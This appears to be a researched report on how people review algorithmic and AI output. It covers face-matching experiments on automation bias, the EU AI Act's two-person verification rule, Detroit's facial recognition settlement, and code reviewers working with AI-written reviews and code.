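Every accurate system helped the volunteers, but they never did as well as the system would have done alone. In the top row, they made about 14 mistakes in 84 pairs, and the system made two. In at least 12 of those 14 cases, they must therefore have overruled a correct answer, even though they knew that the system was right 97.6% of the time.

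They also let errors through. In that experiment, a wrong answer from the system lowered accuracy by about five percentage points on pairs showing the same person and by 15 on pairs showing different people. Carragher and Hancock expected people to do better when the system failed only on pairs that at least 89% of people judge correctly alone, but accuracy fell on those pairs too. The volunteers scored 82.9%, but would have scored above 99% if they had answered those eight pairs as people do unaided and followed the system on the other 76.

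The copying model reproduces their scores with the six accurate systems if they adopted the system's answer 36% to 50% of the time. For the system that was barely better than chance, the rate was at most 5%, whether or not they knew its accuracy. So they could tell the accurate systems from the inaccurate one, but could hardly tell when an accurate system was wrong.

Hiding the system's answers from these volunteers would have caused a different problem, because they got about a quarter of the pairs wrong when working alone. They would have disputed roughly that share of the system's answers, nearly all of them correct, and an arbiter would have had to settle about 20 disputes to find two errors.

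### Trained examiners and online volunteers

Carragher and Hancock suggest collecting the two judgements separately and averaging them, with more weight for whichever source has been more accurate in the past. They would also let the person flag glaring mistakes. Phillips and colleagues used a simple average, but they combined algorithms only with examiners, reviewers and super-recognisers, not with students. The weights matter because an equal average of a 97.6% accurate system and a person who is right three times in four might well be less accurate than the system alone, even if both judge blind.

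For the same reason, visibility can't explain all of the difference between the two studies. The examiners had three months for 20 pairs, while Carragher and Hancock's volunteers took 18 minutes on average for the whole test. The volunteers were also much less able. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* reports average scores on another hard test of 97% for super-recognisers, 90% for forensic examiners and 82% for students. A fair comparison would use two groups of equally able examiners, show one group the algorithm's score before they rate the pairs and the other group afterwards, and then average the ratings in both.

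Training might keep examiners from being swayed by a wrong label, as it seems to have done for the fingerprint specialists who became more cautious when they saw a suggested conclusion. But the passport officers' scores show that checking faces at work is not the same as forensic training.

### Telling people more about the system

One response to these results is to give people better information about the system. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, tried this with a real algorithm that was right on about 93% of pairs. In one experiment, 94 people judged some pairs without AI and others with predictions from an algorithm they believed was 95% accurate, 70% accurate or of unknown accuracy. They did best with no accuracy figure, but the three versions didn't differ significantly.

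In another experiment, adding a similarity percentage to each prediction raised accuracy by 1.13 percentage points and made people more certain of their answers. The percentage helped only when the prediction was right. Carragher and Hancock had found no significant benefit from similarity scores.

The researchers also varied how many pairs showed different people, since impostors are rare at a real border. When 10% or 5% of pairs showed different people, instead of half, participants were more inclined to answer "match", but their overall accuracy didn't change significantly. Each of those rounds had only four or two different-person pairs, so the experiment can't show much about how well people would spot an impostor.

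The group average did not exceed the AI's accuracy in any of the three experiments. Some individuals did better than the AI, including 40 of the 94 people in the round with no accuracy figure. However, 30 of the 94 also beat it in the round with no AI, which makes that result less encouraging.

### Advice that appears only after a disagreement

Another option is to change when people see the AI's answer. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) tested three ways of delaying the answer, using similar faces and an AI that was right on 92.5% of pairs.

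In the first experiment, 80 people could ask for the AI's answer, and did so for 26.5% of pairs. They tended to follow the answer when they asked for it, but they also made mistakes that the AI could have corrected on pairs where they felt no need to ask. When the AI was right, they were slightly less accurate than when they always saw its answer. Overall accuracy was about the same in both conditions.

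The 77 people in the second experiment always saw the AI's answer but had to ask for its similarity score. They asked for it on 12.6% of pairs, and on those pairs they followed the AI less often, even when it was right. They probably asked because they already doubted the answer, and the score didn't change their minds.

The third experiment used a version of "judge first, then see". Each of 86 people judged 40 pairs with no AI, 40 with the AI's answer beside the faces, and 40 in which they answered first and saw the AI's answer only if it contradicted theirs. They could then revise their answer. They knew that a contradiction did not necessarily mean they were wrong.

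Final accuracy in this condition was 93.17%, marginally better than the AI alone. When the AI's answer was visible from the start, the published breakdown implies 92.3%, and the difference between the two was not statistically significant. The mistakes were distributed differently, however:

| Final mistakes per 1,000 pairs | AI answer visible from the start | AI answer shown only after a disagreement |
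|---|---|---|
| AI right, person wrong | 56 | 40 |
| AI wrong, person agreed after seeing its answer | 21 | 9 |
| AI wrong, person agreed without seeing its answer | none | 19 |
| Total | 77 | 68 |

The 19 are shared errors, in which the person and the AI make the same mistake. Because they don't disagree, no warning appears and the mistake goes through. People gave the AI's wrong answer unprompted on 25.6% of the pairs that it misjudged, but were wrong on only 10.6% of the pairs that it got right, so some pairs were evidently hard for both. The correlation between their errors works out at about 0.12, close to the figure for fingerprint examiners' wrong exclusions. That modest correlation doubles the number of shared errors, from the roughly nine per 1,000 expected without it to 19.

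These first answers also cast doubt on some of the evidence for overreliance. In the experiment on stated accuracy, people did 19.3% better when the AI's prediction was right than when it was wrong. But people who hadn't yet seen any AI answer were right on 89.4% of the pairs it classified correctly and 74.4% of those it didn't, a gap of about the same size. Much of the difference may exist because the pairs the AI got wrong were harder. Carragher and Hancock's comparison is more convincing because it used the same pairs with and without a wrong label.

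### Why people resisted correct warnings

When the AI was right and the person's first answer was wrong, people kept their answer 41% of the time. They had already formed a view of the faces, and the AI's answer contradicted it without giving a reason. If the AI's answer is visible from the start, an unsure person can rely on it before forming a view. People who switched to the correct answer were no more confident than people who ended up wrong, but those who correctly rejected the AI's advice were more confident.

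Some of this resistance was reasonable. The AI was right on 92.5% of all pairs but, by calculation from the published percentages, on only 64% of those where it disagreed with the person. Disagreement suggests that the pair is hard or that one of the two has made a mistake, so both are less reliable on these pairs than usual. By choosing for themselves, people settled 68% of the disagreements correctly, four percentage points more than if they had always deferred to the AI. That difference accounts for all of their small lead over the AI.

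Kokje and colleagues conclude that delayed advice reduces overreliance but also makes people reject more correct advice. This holds for the pairs on which advice appeared, but delayed advice appeared only when the person had already chosen the opposite answer. Across all pairs, people ended up wrong despite a correct AI less often with delayed advice (40 per 1,000 pairs) than with the AI's answer visible from the start (56). If their first answers reflect how they would have done unaided, they would have made about 98 such mistakes per 1,000 pairs without advice. Showing the AI's answer from the start would then have removed about 42 of these, and showing it after a disagreement about 58.

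A wrong warning also did more damage than a wrong answer that was visible throughout. People gave up a correct first answer in 16% of the cases where the warning was wrong, which brought uncorrected AI errors to 28 per 1,000, compared with 21 when the AI's answer was always visible. A contradiction may therefore influence people more than a constant label, whether the AI is right or wrong. It also makes them look at the faces again, which could by itself correct some mistakes. The result for wrong advice is less certain than the one for correct advice, because the AI misjudged only nine of the 120 pairs.

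The researchers suggest delaying the algorithm's advice where a mistake would be serious, as in passport control or healthcare, and showing it at once where speed matters more. They add that when an algorithm is far more accurate than its users, rejecting correct advice becomes the greater danger. Passport control may fit both descriptions, so whether to delay the advice depends on how accurate the officers and the algorithm are on the faces checked there.

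An organisation could instead send the disagreements to an arbiter, who would have reviewed about 15% of pairs in this experiment. Even a perfect arbiter could not have raised accuracy above 98.1%, because the arbiter would not have seen the pairs that the person and the AI both got wrong. To find such errors, the organisation would have to recheck a sample of the pairs on which the person and the AI agreed.

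## The European Union's two-person rule for biometric identification

The European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act, requires a second human check of some biometric matches, but this rule doesn't apply yet. The Act has been taking effect in stages since 2024. The rule is in the fifth paragraph of Article 14, which concerns human oversight of systems that the law classes as high-risk. It covers *remote biometric identification*, such as searching a database for a face from a security camera. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the organisation using the system may not take any action or decision based on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it.

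The rule applies only to matches, so nobody has to check a search that found no one or a candidate whom the first person rejected. This is the strict rule described earlier, under which both reviewers must flag a case, so it works well only if they seldom accept the same false match.

### Who has to follow the rule

The European Commission's *Recital 17* page defines identification as remote if the system works out who someone is without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a database. Its examples include identifying offenders from stadium cameras after an incident, tracing a burglar from a private camera, and finding public figures in a broadcaster's archive. Unlocking a phone or logging in to a bank doesn't count, nor does a camera at a stadium entrance if people have to step in front of it to get in. By the same reasoning, an automatic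 gate that compares a traveller with their own passport photograph should fall outside the rule.

Police, migration, border and asylum authorities are exempt from the two-person requirement only if European or national law considers it disproportionate. Article 14 sets no test for what counts as disproportionate. A broadcaster could therefore need two people to confirm that a politician appears in old footage, while a police force in the same country needs only one before it questions a suspect. The rest of Article 14 would still apply to the police, including the requirement that the staff who oversee the system be able to disregard or reverse its output.

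### What "separately" requires

The Act doesn't define "separately". The closest thing to an explanation is *Recital 73*, part of the introductory text that courts use to interpret the law but that creates no obligations itself. It settles some practical questions and leaves others open:

| Question | Best answer | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| May the system's operator be one of the two? | Yes | Recital |
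| May the two work for different organisations? | Yes | Recital |
| Can automatic logs be enough to document the two checks? | Yes | Recital |
| Must the second person be unaware of the first one's answer? | Probably not | Interpretation |
| Must either person be unaware of the algorithm's proposed match? | No | Interpretation |
| May the organisation act if a third person outvotes one who refused? | Unclear | Interpretation |

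"Separately" can reasonably be read to mean that the second review is blind. The recital justifies the rule by the serious consequences of a false match, and a second person who just accepts the first person's answer does little to prevent false matches. The words "verified and confirmed" also suggest that each person has to examine the evidence, not just approve a colleague's conclusion.

The case against reading the rule as requiring blind review is stronger. Legislators could easily have written that neither person may know the other's answer, but they didn't. The recital also says that the requirement shouldn't cause unnecessary burden or delay. "Separately" seems more naturally to mean that two people must each do their own check, so that one can't sign for both, which would leave organisations free to choose whether the review is blind. Even the word "independently" might not have made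 blind review mandatory, since breast screening researchers have used it for readers who could see each other's opinions.

Letting the operator be one of the two people who verify a match weakens the check further. The operator may have chosen the image, sharpened it and picked one candidate from a ranked list. An operator who then verifies the match is partly checking their own work, and only the other person reviews it without having been involved earlier.

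Hiding the operator's answer from the second person wouldn't hide the algorithm's. Both people know that the system proposed the match they are checking, and people who compare faces tend to move towards an algorithm's answer, as the experiments described earlier found. Under the Act, the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, but Article 14 doesn't require the organisation to withhold anything from them. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis, notes that the law names the bias without explaining it. It also argues that breaches would be hard to prove, because for many decisions nobody can establish what an unbiased reviewer would have concluded.

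A reviewer can't verify a match without seeing the two faces, but doesn't need the similarity score or the candidate's rank. An organisation could also mix in pairs that it knows show different people, like the decoy fingerprints the FBI considered using, so that reviewers couldn't assume the system had proposed every pair. Article 14 doesn't appear to forbid this.

The article also doesn't clearly rule out using a third person to settle a disagreement. If one of the two people rejects the match, the organisation can't act on it. But the article requires confirmation by "at least two" people, so the organisation might ask a third, get a second confirmation and claim to have complied. If each reviewer accepts 20% of false matches and their errors are uncorrelated, letting a third person settle disagreements raises the number of false matches confirmed from 40 in 1,000 to 104. A court might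 well decide that this defeats the purpose of the rule.

### Postponed until December 2027

The rule was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Less than a month before that date, the European Union adopted an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026). It moved the date for this group of high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 because technical standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready. As of December 2026, organisations do not yet have to follow Article 14(5).

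Even after the new date, the two-person rule does not apply to a system that was already on the market, unless its design changes significantly. The exemption covers the whole model, including units sold later, so a private company could buy an unchanged older model in 2029 and still not need two people to check its matches. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

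No official guidance appears to exist yet on what the two people must do. In May 2026, more than three months late, the Commission published draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026) notes that the draft covers only classification. *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (European Commission, 2026) says that further guidelines will cover the requirements themselves, which would include human oversight. Such guidelines aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

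A *harmonised standard*, a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, could have more practical effect. Once the Union has officially published one, a company that follows it is legally presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. The standards for AI were still in development in late November 2026, when the European Ombudsman called for more openness about the process (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). *Automation Bias in the AI Act* recommends that future standards refer to the latest research on automation bias. They would also be a natural place to specify whether the second reviewer may see the first one's answer.

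### Evidence beyond the face in Detroit

Detroit's police work under more detailed rules, which came out of a lawsuit. Officers wrongly arrested Robert Williams after a facial recognition search, and he sued the city in 2021. The settlement is attached to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024).

The first stage resembles the European rule. An examiner who finds a possible match must "corroborate" it with at least one other examiner and a supervisor, and all three must sign. In a statement quoted in Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024), the police department described its policy as having "three independent sign offs". But the rules don't require anyone to hide the first examiner's conclusion from the other two. The standard form has room for one proposed person and three staff names,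 but no place for each reviewer to record a separate answer.

Detroit's main protection comes after a match has received three signatures. The match is still only an investigative lead, and every report must carry a warning that it isn't a positive identification. Before arresting anyone or requesting a warrant, officers need further reliable evidence from another source, such as phone records or DNA. A match plus a witness picking the same person from a lineup isn't enough.

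The lineup adds so little because the algorithm chooses people who look like the person in the image. If it picks an innocent man, a witness may choose him for the same resemblance, even without knowing that police used an algorithm. The witness's judgement is then blind but not statistically independent of the algorithm's. The ACLU of Michigan, which represented Williams, calls this procedure a "rigged lineup" on its *Facial Recognition* page and says it led to every wrongful arrest from this technology in Detroit.

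Detroit therefore restricts when officers may hold a photo lineup and what the witness may know. A supervisor must first confirm that separate, reliable evidence links the suspect to the crime. The officer who shows the photographs must not know which one is of the suspect, and must show them one at a time. Officers may not include an image from the facial recognition search or tell the witness that they used the technology.

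Later official reviewers, by contrast, do see the algorithm's result. Two senior officers must approve any arrest or warrant request that follows a match, and the approval boxes are on the facial recognition report. Officers must also attach the report to the warrant request. This makes sense because these reviewers have to judge whether the other evidence is good enough without the match, and they need to know how the investigation began. The report must describe any flaws in the image and any changes that staff made to it, and state how many other photographs of the same person the database holds and when each was taken. If a search returned one old photograph of a man but none of his recent ones, reviewers would have reason to doubt the match.

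The court can enforce the settlement until June 2028. Police also had to audit their cases from 2017 to 2023 and notify prosecutors of any arrest or warrant that was based on a match without independent evidence.

Article 14(5) adds two human judgements of the same images, which should catch a match that a careful person can see is wrong. It gives less protection against a close resemblance, which can fool both people. It doesn't itself require any other evidence, although other laws may. Detroit's rule does require other evidence, so it would still help if every examiner made the same mistake. In the Madrid case, evidence unrelated to the fingerprint might have helped Brandon Mayfield more than another examiner would have, since several had already accepted the match.

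### Two records of the same match

Suppose someone throws a flare at a football match, and the stadium's system flags a season-ticket holder as the possible culprit. Assume the search is lawful and the club needs two confirmations before it can ban him.

In a visible procedure, the operator who ran the search compares the two photographs and confirms the match. The software then sends the pair, with the operator's name and answer, to a supervisor, who also confirms it. In a blind procedure, the software sends the pair to both people and shows neither the other's answer until it has saved both. If either person rejects the match, the club doesn't act on it.

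Blind second review and second review of a visible first decision probably both comply with Article 14(5), and their logs could look identical. The European Commission's *Article 12* page lists what the system's log must contain at a minimum: when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the image that led to a match, and who took part in the verification. The log doesn't have to include what each person saw or answered, or who answered first.

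If the log holds only that minimum, the two names show who took part. If it also records both answers, a log from the visible procedure shows that two people approved the match, but not whether the supervisor compared the faces or trusted the operator. Under the blind procedure, if the log also records when each person answered and what was on their screen, the club could show that the supervisor didn't take the answer from the operator's screen, though not that the two hadn't talked. A court might give the club some credit for this, as mock jurors did for a radiologist who read a scan before seeing the AI's result.

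Neither record proves that the season-ticket holder threw the flare. Even two blind reviewers can accept the same false match, especially when an algorithm has searched a large database for lookalikes.

The club would learn more if it also recorded rejected matches. If supervisors reject one match in ten when they work blind, but one in fifty of a comparable set when they can see the operator's answer, many of the signatures in the visible procedure probably reflect the operator's judgement more than the supervisor's.

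## Code reviewers who see the proposed change and earlier comments

Many software teams also require a second person's approval, but their reviewers can usually see almost everything that came before. A programmer edits one or more files and submits the edits as a proposed change, called a *pull request* on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. The review tool shows the old and new versions of each file, the author's name, and a description of the change. Reviewers comment on particular lines, and the author replies or revises the code, sometimes over several rounds. Once the reviewers approve, the author merges the change into the main program.

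Murphy-Hill, Dicker and colleagues describe this procedure at Google in *Engineering Impacts of Anonymous Author Code Review*. Of the changes they studied, 55% had one reviewer and 29% had two. A typical review took about four minutes of active work.

A team could hide the earlier comments and approvals, the author's name and even the description of the change from a second reviewer, but not the code itself. A second radiologist starts from the same image as the first, while a code reviewer starts from someone else's solution and must judge whether it is right. If the author misunderstood the problem, well-written code may still convince the reviewer. To work through the problem independently, the reviewer would have to write the program again.

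### A comment that reminded reviewers what to look for

In *Primers or Reminders?*, Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020) tested whether earlier comments distort later reviews. They suspected *availability bias*, the tendency to be swayed by whatever comes easily to mind. A reviewer who has just read about one kind of bug might look for more of the same and overlook other kinds.

Researchers gave each of 85 developers one of two short Java programs to review. Each program contained three planted bugs, two of one kind and one of another. About half of the developers saw a comment, apparently from an earlier reviewer, that pointed out one of the two bugs of the same kind. The others saw no comments.

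In the first program, the matching bugs could make the code crash if another part of the program passed it an empty value. Reviewers seldom check for this because they assume the other part already has. In the second program, the matching bugs made the code give wrong answers for unusual inputs, called *corner cases*, which reviewers normally do check.

| Bug still to be found | Found with the comment visible | Found with no comment |
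|---|---|---|
| First program, same kind as the comment | 13 of 21 | 2 of 17 |
| First program, different kind | 14 of 21 | 14 of 17 |
| Second program, same kind as the comment | 10 of 22 | 8 of 25 |
| Second program, different kind | 13 of 22 | 16 of 25 |

When an earlier comment pointed out a neglected kind of bug, 62% of reviewers found the other bug of that kind, compared with 12% without the comment. A comment about corner cases had no clear effect. Spadini and colleagues conclude that comments act as reminders, and that their data give teams no reason to start hiding them.

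This is good evidence against a general claim that visible comments harm review. It also shows a benefit that blind review can't provide. If two reviewers both habitually ignore empty values, keeping them apart won't help either of them find a bug involving those values, but a comment from someone who happened to notice such a bug can help.

The evidence that comments do no harm is weaker. In both programs, reviewers who saw a comment found the other kind of bug somewhat less often (67% against 82% in one, 59% against 64% in the other). Together, these results are compatible with anything from a loss of about 30 percentage points to a gain of about 10. Spadini and colleagues argue that a larger sample would reveal at most a trivial effect, but a fall from 82% to 67% would matter to a team that relies on review.

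The visible comment was also always correct and always reported a bug. In the Dutch screening programme, the harm seems to have come from seeing a colleague's "normal" decision. Nobody in this experiment saw the equivalent in code review, which is an approval of a faulty change. The experiment also had no group that reviewed the code first and saw the comment afterwards. That order might keep the benefit of the reminder and avoid the possible distraction.

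### Earlier approvals and the author's description

Most of the evidence on earlier approvals comes from project records. *Review Dynamics and Their Impact on Software Quality* (Thongtanunam and Hassan, 2021) analysed 83,750 proposed changes to OpenStack and Qt, two open-source projects whose reviewers vote on each change. Reviewers were more likely to approve a change if more of the earlier votes were positive, it had fewer earlier comments, and they had often reviewed the same author's work. This visible information predicted their votes better than characteristics of the change itself, such as the number of added lines. One reviewer justified an approval by saying that a colleague had "already +1'd this patch as well".

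That reviewer was openly following a colleague, but the overall pattern could arise without copying, because good changes tend to win everyone's approval. The share of reviewers who agreed with earlier votes was linked to later defects, but much less strongly than the characteristics of the change and how much review it received. Thongtanunam and Hassan therefore think software teams needn't worry much about the effect on quality.

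Even less evidence exists on descriptions. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) reports that longer descriptions may attract more reviewers, but this doesn't show whether those reviewers find more bugs. A fair experiment would hide the author's explanation of why the solution works but keep the statement of purpose, because reviewers need to know what the code is supposed to do. No published experiment appears to have done this, or to have hidden earlier approvals at random and then counted the bugs that reviewers missed.

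### The order of the files

Review tools usually list the files in a change alphabetically. In *Code review effectiveness*, Bacchelli reports that reviewers start with the first file in more than half of reviews. *First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022) examined 219,476 pull requests and found that files nearer the top received more comments.

The researchers then ran an experiment with 106 participants, who reviewed a change of five files with one bug in the first file and another in the last. They renamed the files for about half of the participants to swap the positions of the two bugs. Reviewers found a corner-case bug 61% of the time when its file came first and 36% when it came last. For the other bug, a missing "break" command, the figures were 52% and 43%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants had the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes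 on average and the last for 6.1. Yet more than 70% of them thought that a bug's position had not affected whether they found it.

The effect looks smaller in everyday work. *Assessing the Impact of File Ordering Strategies on Code Review Process* (Bagirov, Derakhshanfar and colleagues, 2023) found only a weak correlation (−0.12) between a file's position and the number of comments it received in a large project at the software company JetBrains. In the 330,343 pull requests studied in *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026), the share of files that later needed a bug fix rose from 56.7% in first place to 61.5% in thirtieth. Only a very large change has a thirtieth file, so part of that increase may reflect the size of the change.

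File order can also make two blind reviewers miss the same bugs. Suppose both reviewers find the corner-case bug at the rates Fregnan and colleagues measured, and the bug is equally likely to be in the first file or the last. They will both miss it about 28% of the time if they see the files in the same order, and about 25% of the time if one of them sees the list in reverse. The gain is modest, but reversing a list takes almost no effort.

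Changing the order can also lead reviewers to find more problems of one kind and fewer of another. *Test-Driven Code Review* (Spadini, Palomba and colleagues, 2019) varied whether developers first saw the main code or its tests, the small programs that check whether the code works. Those who saw the tests first found more bugs in the tests and the same share of bugs in the main code, but fewer of the main code's maintainability problems, such as misleading names.

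### Hiding the author's name

A trusted author's name may reassure a reviewer much as an earlier approval does. Seeing the name can also lead to unfair treatment. In *The Pushback Effects of Race, Ethnicity, Gender, and Age in Code Review*, Murphy-Hill and Cheng (2022) found that how much reviewers resisted a change varied with its author's race, ethnicity, gender, and age.

In the field experiment at Google, 300 engineers used a browser extension that removed authors' names from the review tool and related emails. They reported on 5,217 reviews. Another 95 engineers reviewed with names visible. Engineers who couldn't see the names still identified the author correctly in 77% of ordinary reviews, mostly from the part of the program being changed or the kind of change. They identified the author in only 5% of separate checks of coding style, for which Google assigns reviewers at random.

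Hiding names had no significant effect on reviewing time, and Google's engineers were no more likely to undo the changes later. This suggests that removing the name from the screen does little harm. But most reviewers still knew whose work they were reading, so the results don't show what would happen if they didn't. Murphy-Hill and colleagues didn't measure whether hiding names reduced bias.

Engineers asked to see the author's name in about 1% of reviews, sometimes with good reason. In one case, the author was joining the list of people responsible for a piece of code, so the reviewer had to know who it was.

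### Reading alone before an inspection meeting

Before online review tools, many teams used formal *inspections*. Each inspector studied a document or program alone, and the group then met to pool its findings, so inspectors formed their own opinions before hearing their colleagues'.

In the 1990s, the software researcher Lawrence Votta questioned whether inspection meetings were worth holding. In a 1995 experiment on requirements documents, Adam Porter, Votta and Victor Basili found that the meetings produced no net gain. Inspectors noticed new faults in the meetings, but these were offset by faults that individuals had found alone and the group left off its final list. Merging the individual lists would have avoided those losses, though someone would still have had to remove false alarms.

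Porter and Votta also gave inspectors specific instructions about which faults to look for. If each inspector has different instructions, they should be less likely to miss the same faults. *Test-Driven Code Review* cites two sets of follow-up experiments that confirmed the method's benefit and two other studies that contradicted it.

These results may not apply to current code review. *Peer Review on Open-Source Software Projects* describes experts who review small changes at different times and calls this "drastically different from traditional inspection". People can lose a finding more easily in a meeting about a long document than in a written comment on a line of code.

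### Twenty-seven programs written separately

Writing a program again without seeing the first version is the closest software equivalent of a blind second judgement. Some safety-critical systems used two programs in the 1980s, including the railway signals around Gothenburg, which turned red whenever the programs disagreed. This protects passengers only if the programs don't make the same mistake.

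In a 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested how often that happens. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that used radar data to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. They all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with one another. Each program first had to pass its own set of 200 random test cases. The sets differed so that the tests wouldn't filter out a fault the programs all shared. The researchers then ran every program on a million more cases and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference version.

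Six of the programs never failed, and the least reliable was right 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed together in 1,255 cases, and eight failed together in two of those. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that if failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together in only about 127 cases.

The error correlation behind this result is only about 0.02, based on published counts that imply an average pair of programs failed together in about 13 cases per million. A correlation that small would hardly matter for two radiologists who each miss 20% of cancers. But these programs failed in only 0.07% of cases on average, so independent failures would almost never coincide, and a slight tendency to fail on the same inputs accounts for nearly all the joint failures.

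Some of the shared faults came from similar misunderstandings. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the program used. More than one programmer forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle they form is 180 degrees, not just when it is zero. Programs from both universities failed on the same inputs, and the version by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others. Knight and Leveson didn't think the specification was to blame, because they had already corrected it after an earlier experiment.

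Critics objected that the students had used casual methods and that the program was small. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson point out that a NASA project with 20 programs from four universities also found that failures weren't independent. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI-written programs and counted 429 shared failures, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

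Separate work still reduced failures in the 1986 experiment. A single program failed in 0.07% of cases on average, while groups of three that decided by majority vote failed in 0.004%, an improvement of about 17 times. The improvement would have been more than 600 times if the programs had failed independently, as calculated from their individual failure rates.

Few teams have time to write every change twice. A quicker form of "judge first, then see" would be for the reviewer to read the requirements and list the cases the code must handle before opening the change. According to the documentation in the file-order experiment, customers at membership levels 2 to 4 got a 10% discount, but the code left out level 2. A reviewer who had already listed the level 2 discount would have had a specific case to check. The list wouldn't help if the reviewer forgot the same case as the author, as several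 of the 27 programmers did with points on a straight line.

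## Code reviewers working with AI-written reviews and AI-written code

AI models now write many of the changes that programmers review, and they write reviews too. An AI-written review often appears in the review tool before any colleague has opened the change. A programmer who reads that review before the code is doing a visible second review, like a radiologist who sees software's marks on a mammogram.

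### Developers who started from GPT-4's review

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested how an AI-written review affects the person who reads it. They planted 48 problems, ranging from duplicated code and misleading documentation to logic errors, in 12 small Java and Python programs. They then compared 72 reviews by 29 developers, with 24 reviews in each of three conditions. In the first, the developers had only the code. In the second, they started from a review by OpenAI's GPT-4 and could keep, edit or delete its comments and add their own. In the third, the starting review listed every planted problem. The developers believed an AI had produced this review too, but the researchers had written it and used the AI only to rephrase it.

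| | No starting review | GPT-4's review | Review listing every planted problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems reported per review (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted problems found | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | Usually 100% |
| Different lines commented on, all reviews combined | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Total time (mean) | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |

Developers who started from GPT-4's review reported more problems but found no more of the planted ones. The extra findings were mostly minor: two outside developers rated severity from 1 to 3, and gave the planted problems an average of 2.2 and GPT-4's additional ones 1.6. The differences in time could be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show that AI reviews slow people down. But it gives no sign that they save time, even when the review is complete, probably because developers still have to understand each comment and check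 it against the code.

The developers kept 89% of GPT-4's findings on average. They may have accepted the findings uncritically, or fairly judged that most were right. The researchers planted no false comments, so we can't tell from the experiment how readily a developer would accept one.

The harm came from the problems GPT-4 missed. Its reviews contained 42% of the planted problems on average, and the developers who started from them ended up with about 50%, so they added few of their own. A developer can check every AI comment carefully and still miss a serious bug in a part of the program the AI didn't comment on. The cause is directed attention, so better judgement about the AI's comments wouldn't prevent it.

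A rough estimate suggests that the developers searched less well once they had GPT-4's review. If the correlation between their misses and GPT-4's was about 0.3, as it is between physicians and language models, developers who kept GPT-4's correct findings and searched as well as they did without it would have reached about 64%, rather than 50%. Overlap between what GPT-4 and the developers noticed could explain some of this result. To explain all of it, GPT-4 would have to have found only problems that the developers would have found anyway, which would require a correlation of about 0.85. The estimate is rough because it mixes means and medians.

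The count of different lines supports this. Each review covered about as many lines as before, but the developers who started from GPT-4's review tended to comment on the same ones. If a team has two people review each change, both may neglect the same parts of the program, even if neither sees the other's comments, because both have read the same AI review.

GPT-4 is an old model, and a current one would probably find many more of the problems in programs this small. That would leave fewer for people to miss, but it might also make them less inclined to look. A practitioner quoted in *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) worried that colleagues would assume that "if any other issue exists, the bot would have written it". The third condition gives some idea of how a much better model would affect reviewing time, but not of what people would overlook, because its review included all the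 planted problems. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites an industrial study of 4,335 pull requests in which developers acted on many automated comments but took longer on average to close a request.

Tufano and colleagues recommend showing the AI's review only after the developer has submitted their own comments. This "judge first, then see" order should preserve the developer's own search. But none of their participants worked this way, so the experiment doesn't show how many more bugs this order would catch.

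### Code that carries an AI label

A label may tell reviewers that an AI wrote the code. Researchers can separate the effect of the label from the quality of the code by showing people the same code with and without the label.

Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*, had 447 Microsoft engineers each review four pieces of code. For each piece, they randomly varied whether the author appeared to have used AI and whether the author was a junior or a very senior engineer. The AI label had no detectable effect on ratings of the code or its author, or on the number of comments. The engineers did judge the same code to be better and its author more competent when they believed a senior colleague had written it, but they left about as many comments either way.

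Of these engineers, 97.8% used AI to write code themselves. Butler and colleagues cite a study at a Chinese technology company in which reviewers rated engineers who used AI as 9% less competent. Almost all of this effect came from reviewers who hadn't adopted AI, so the penalty may fade as more people use these tools. Some of the Microsoft engineers may also have overlooked the label, which was part of a short message above the code.

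Reviewers may spend more time on code labelled as AI-generated without examining it more closely. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) reports an eye-tracking study of 32 software practitioners who reviewed human-written code, some of it falsely labelled as AI-generated. They looked at the labelled passages for longer, about 60% longer for one complex passage. But the length of their eye movements didn't change, which suggests that they read the code no more thoroughly.

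The label also included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 participants used it in their review. Some looked back and forth between the prompt and the code to see whether they matched. Part of the extra time may therefore have gone into checking the code against its purpose, which could also be useful when reviewing human-written code.

The two experiments found no evidence that an AI label makes reviewers more lenient. Neither measured how many bugs people caught, so we can't tell from these experiments whether the label makes reviewers more effective.

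### More approvals and fewer comments

Records from real projects show people approving more AI-written code with less comment. Reviewers may have come to trust the AI too much, they may have too much to review, or the code may have improved. These explanations are hard to tell apart because any of them can produce the same records.

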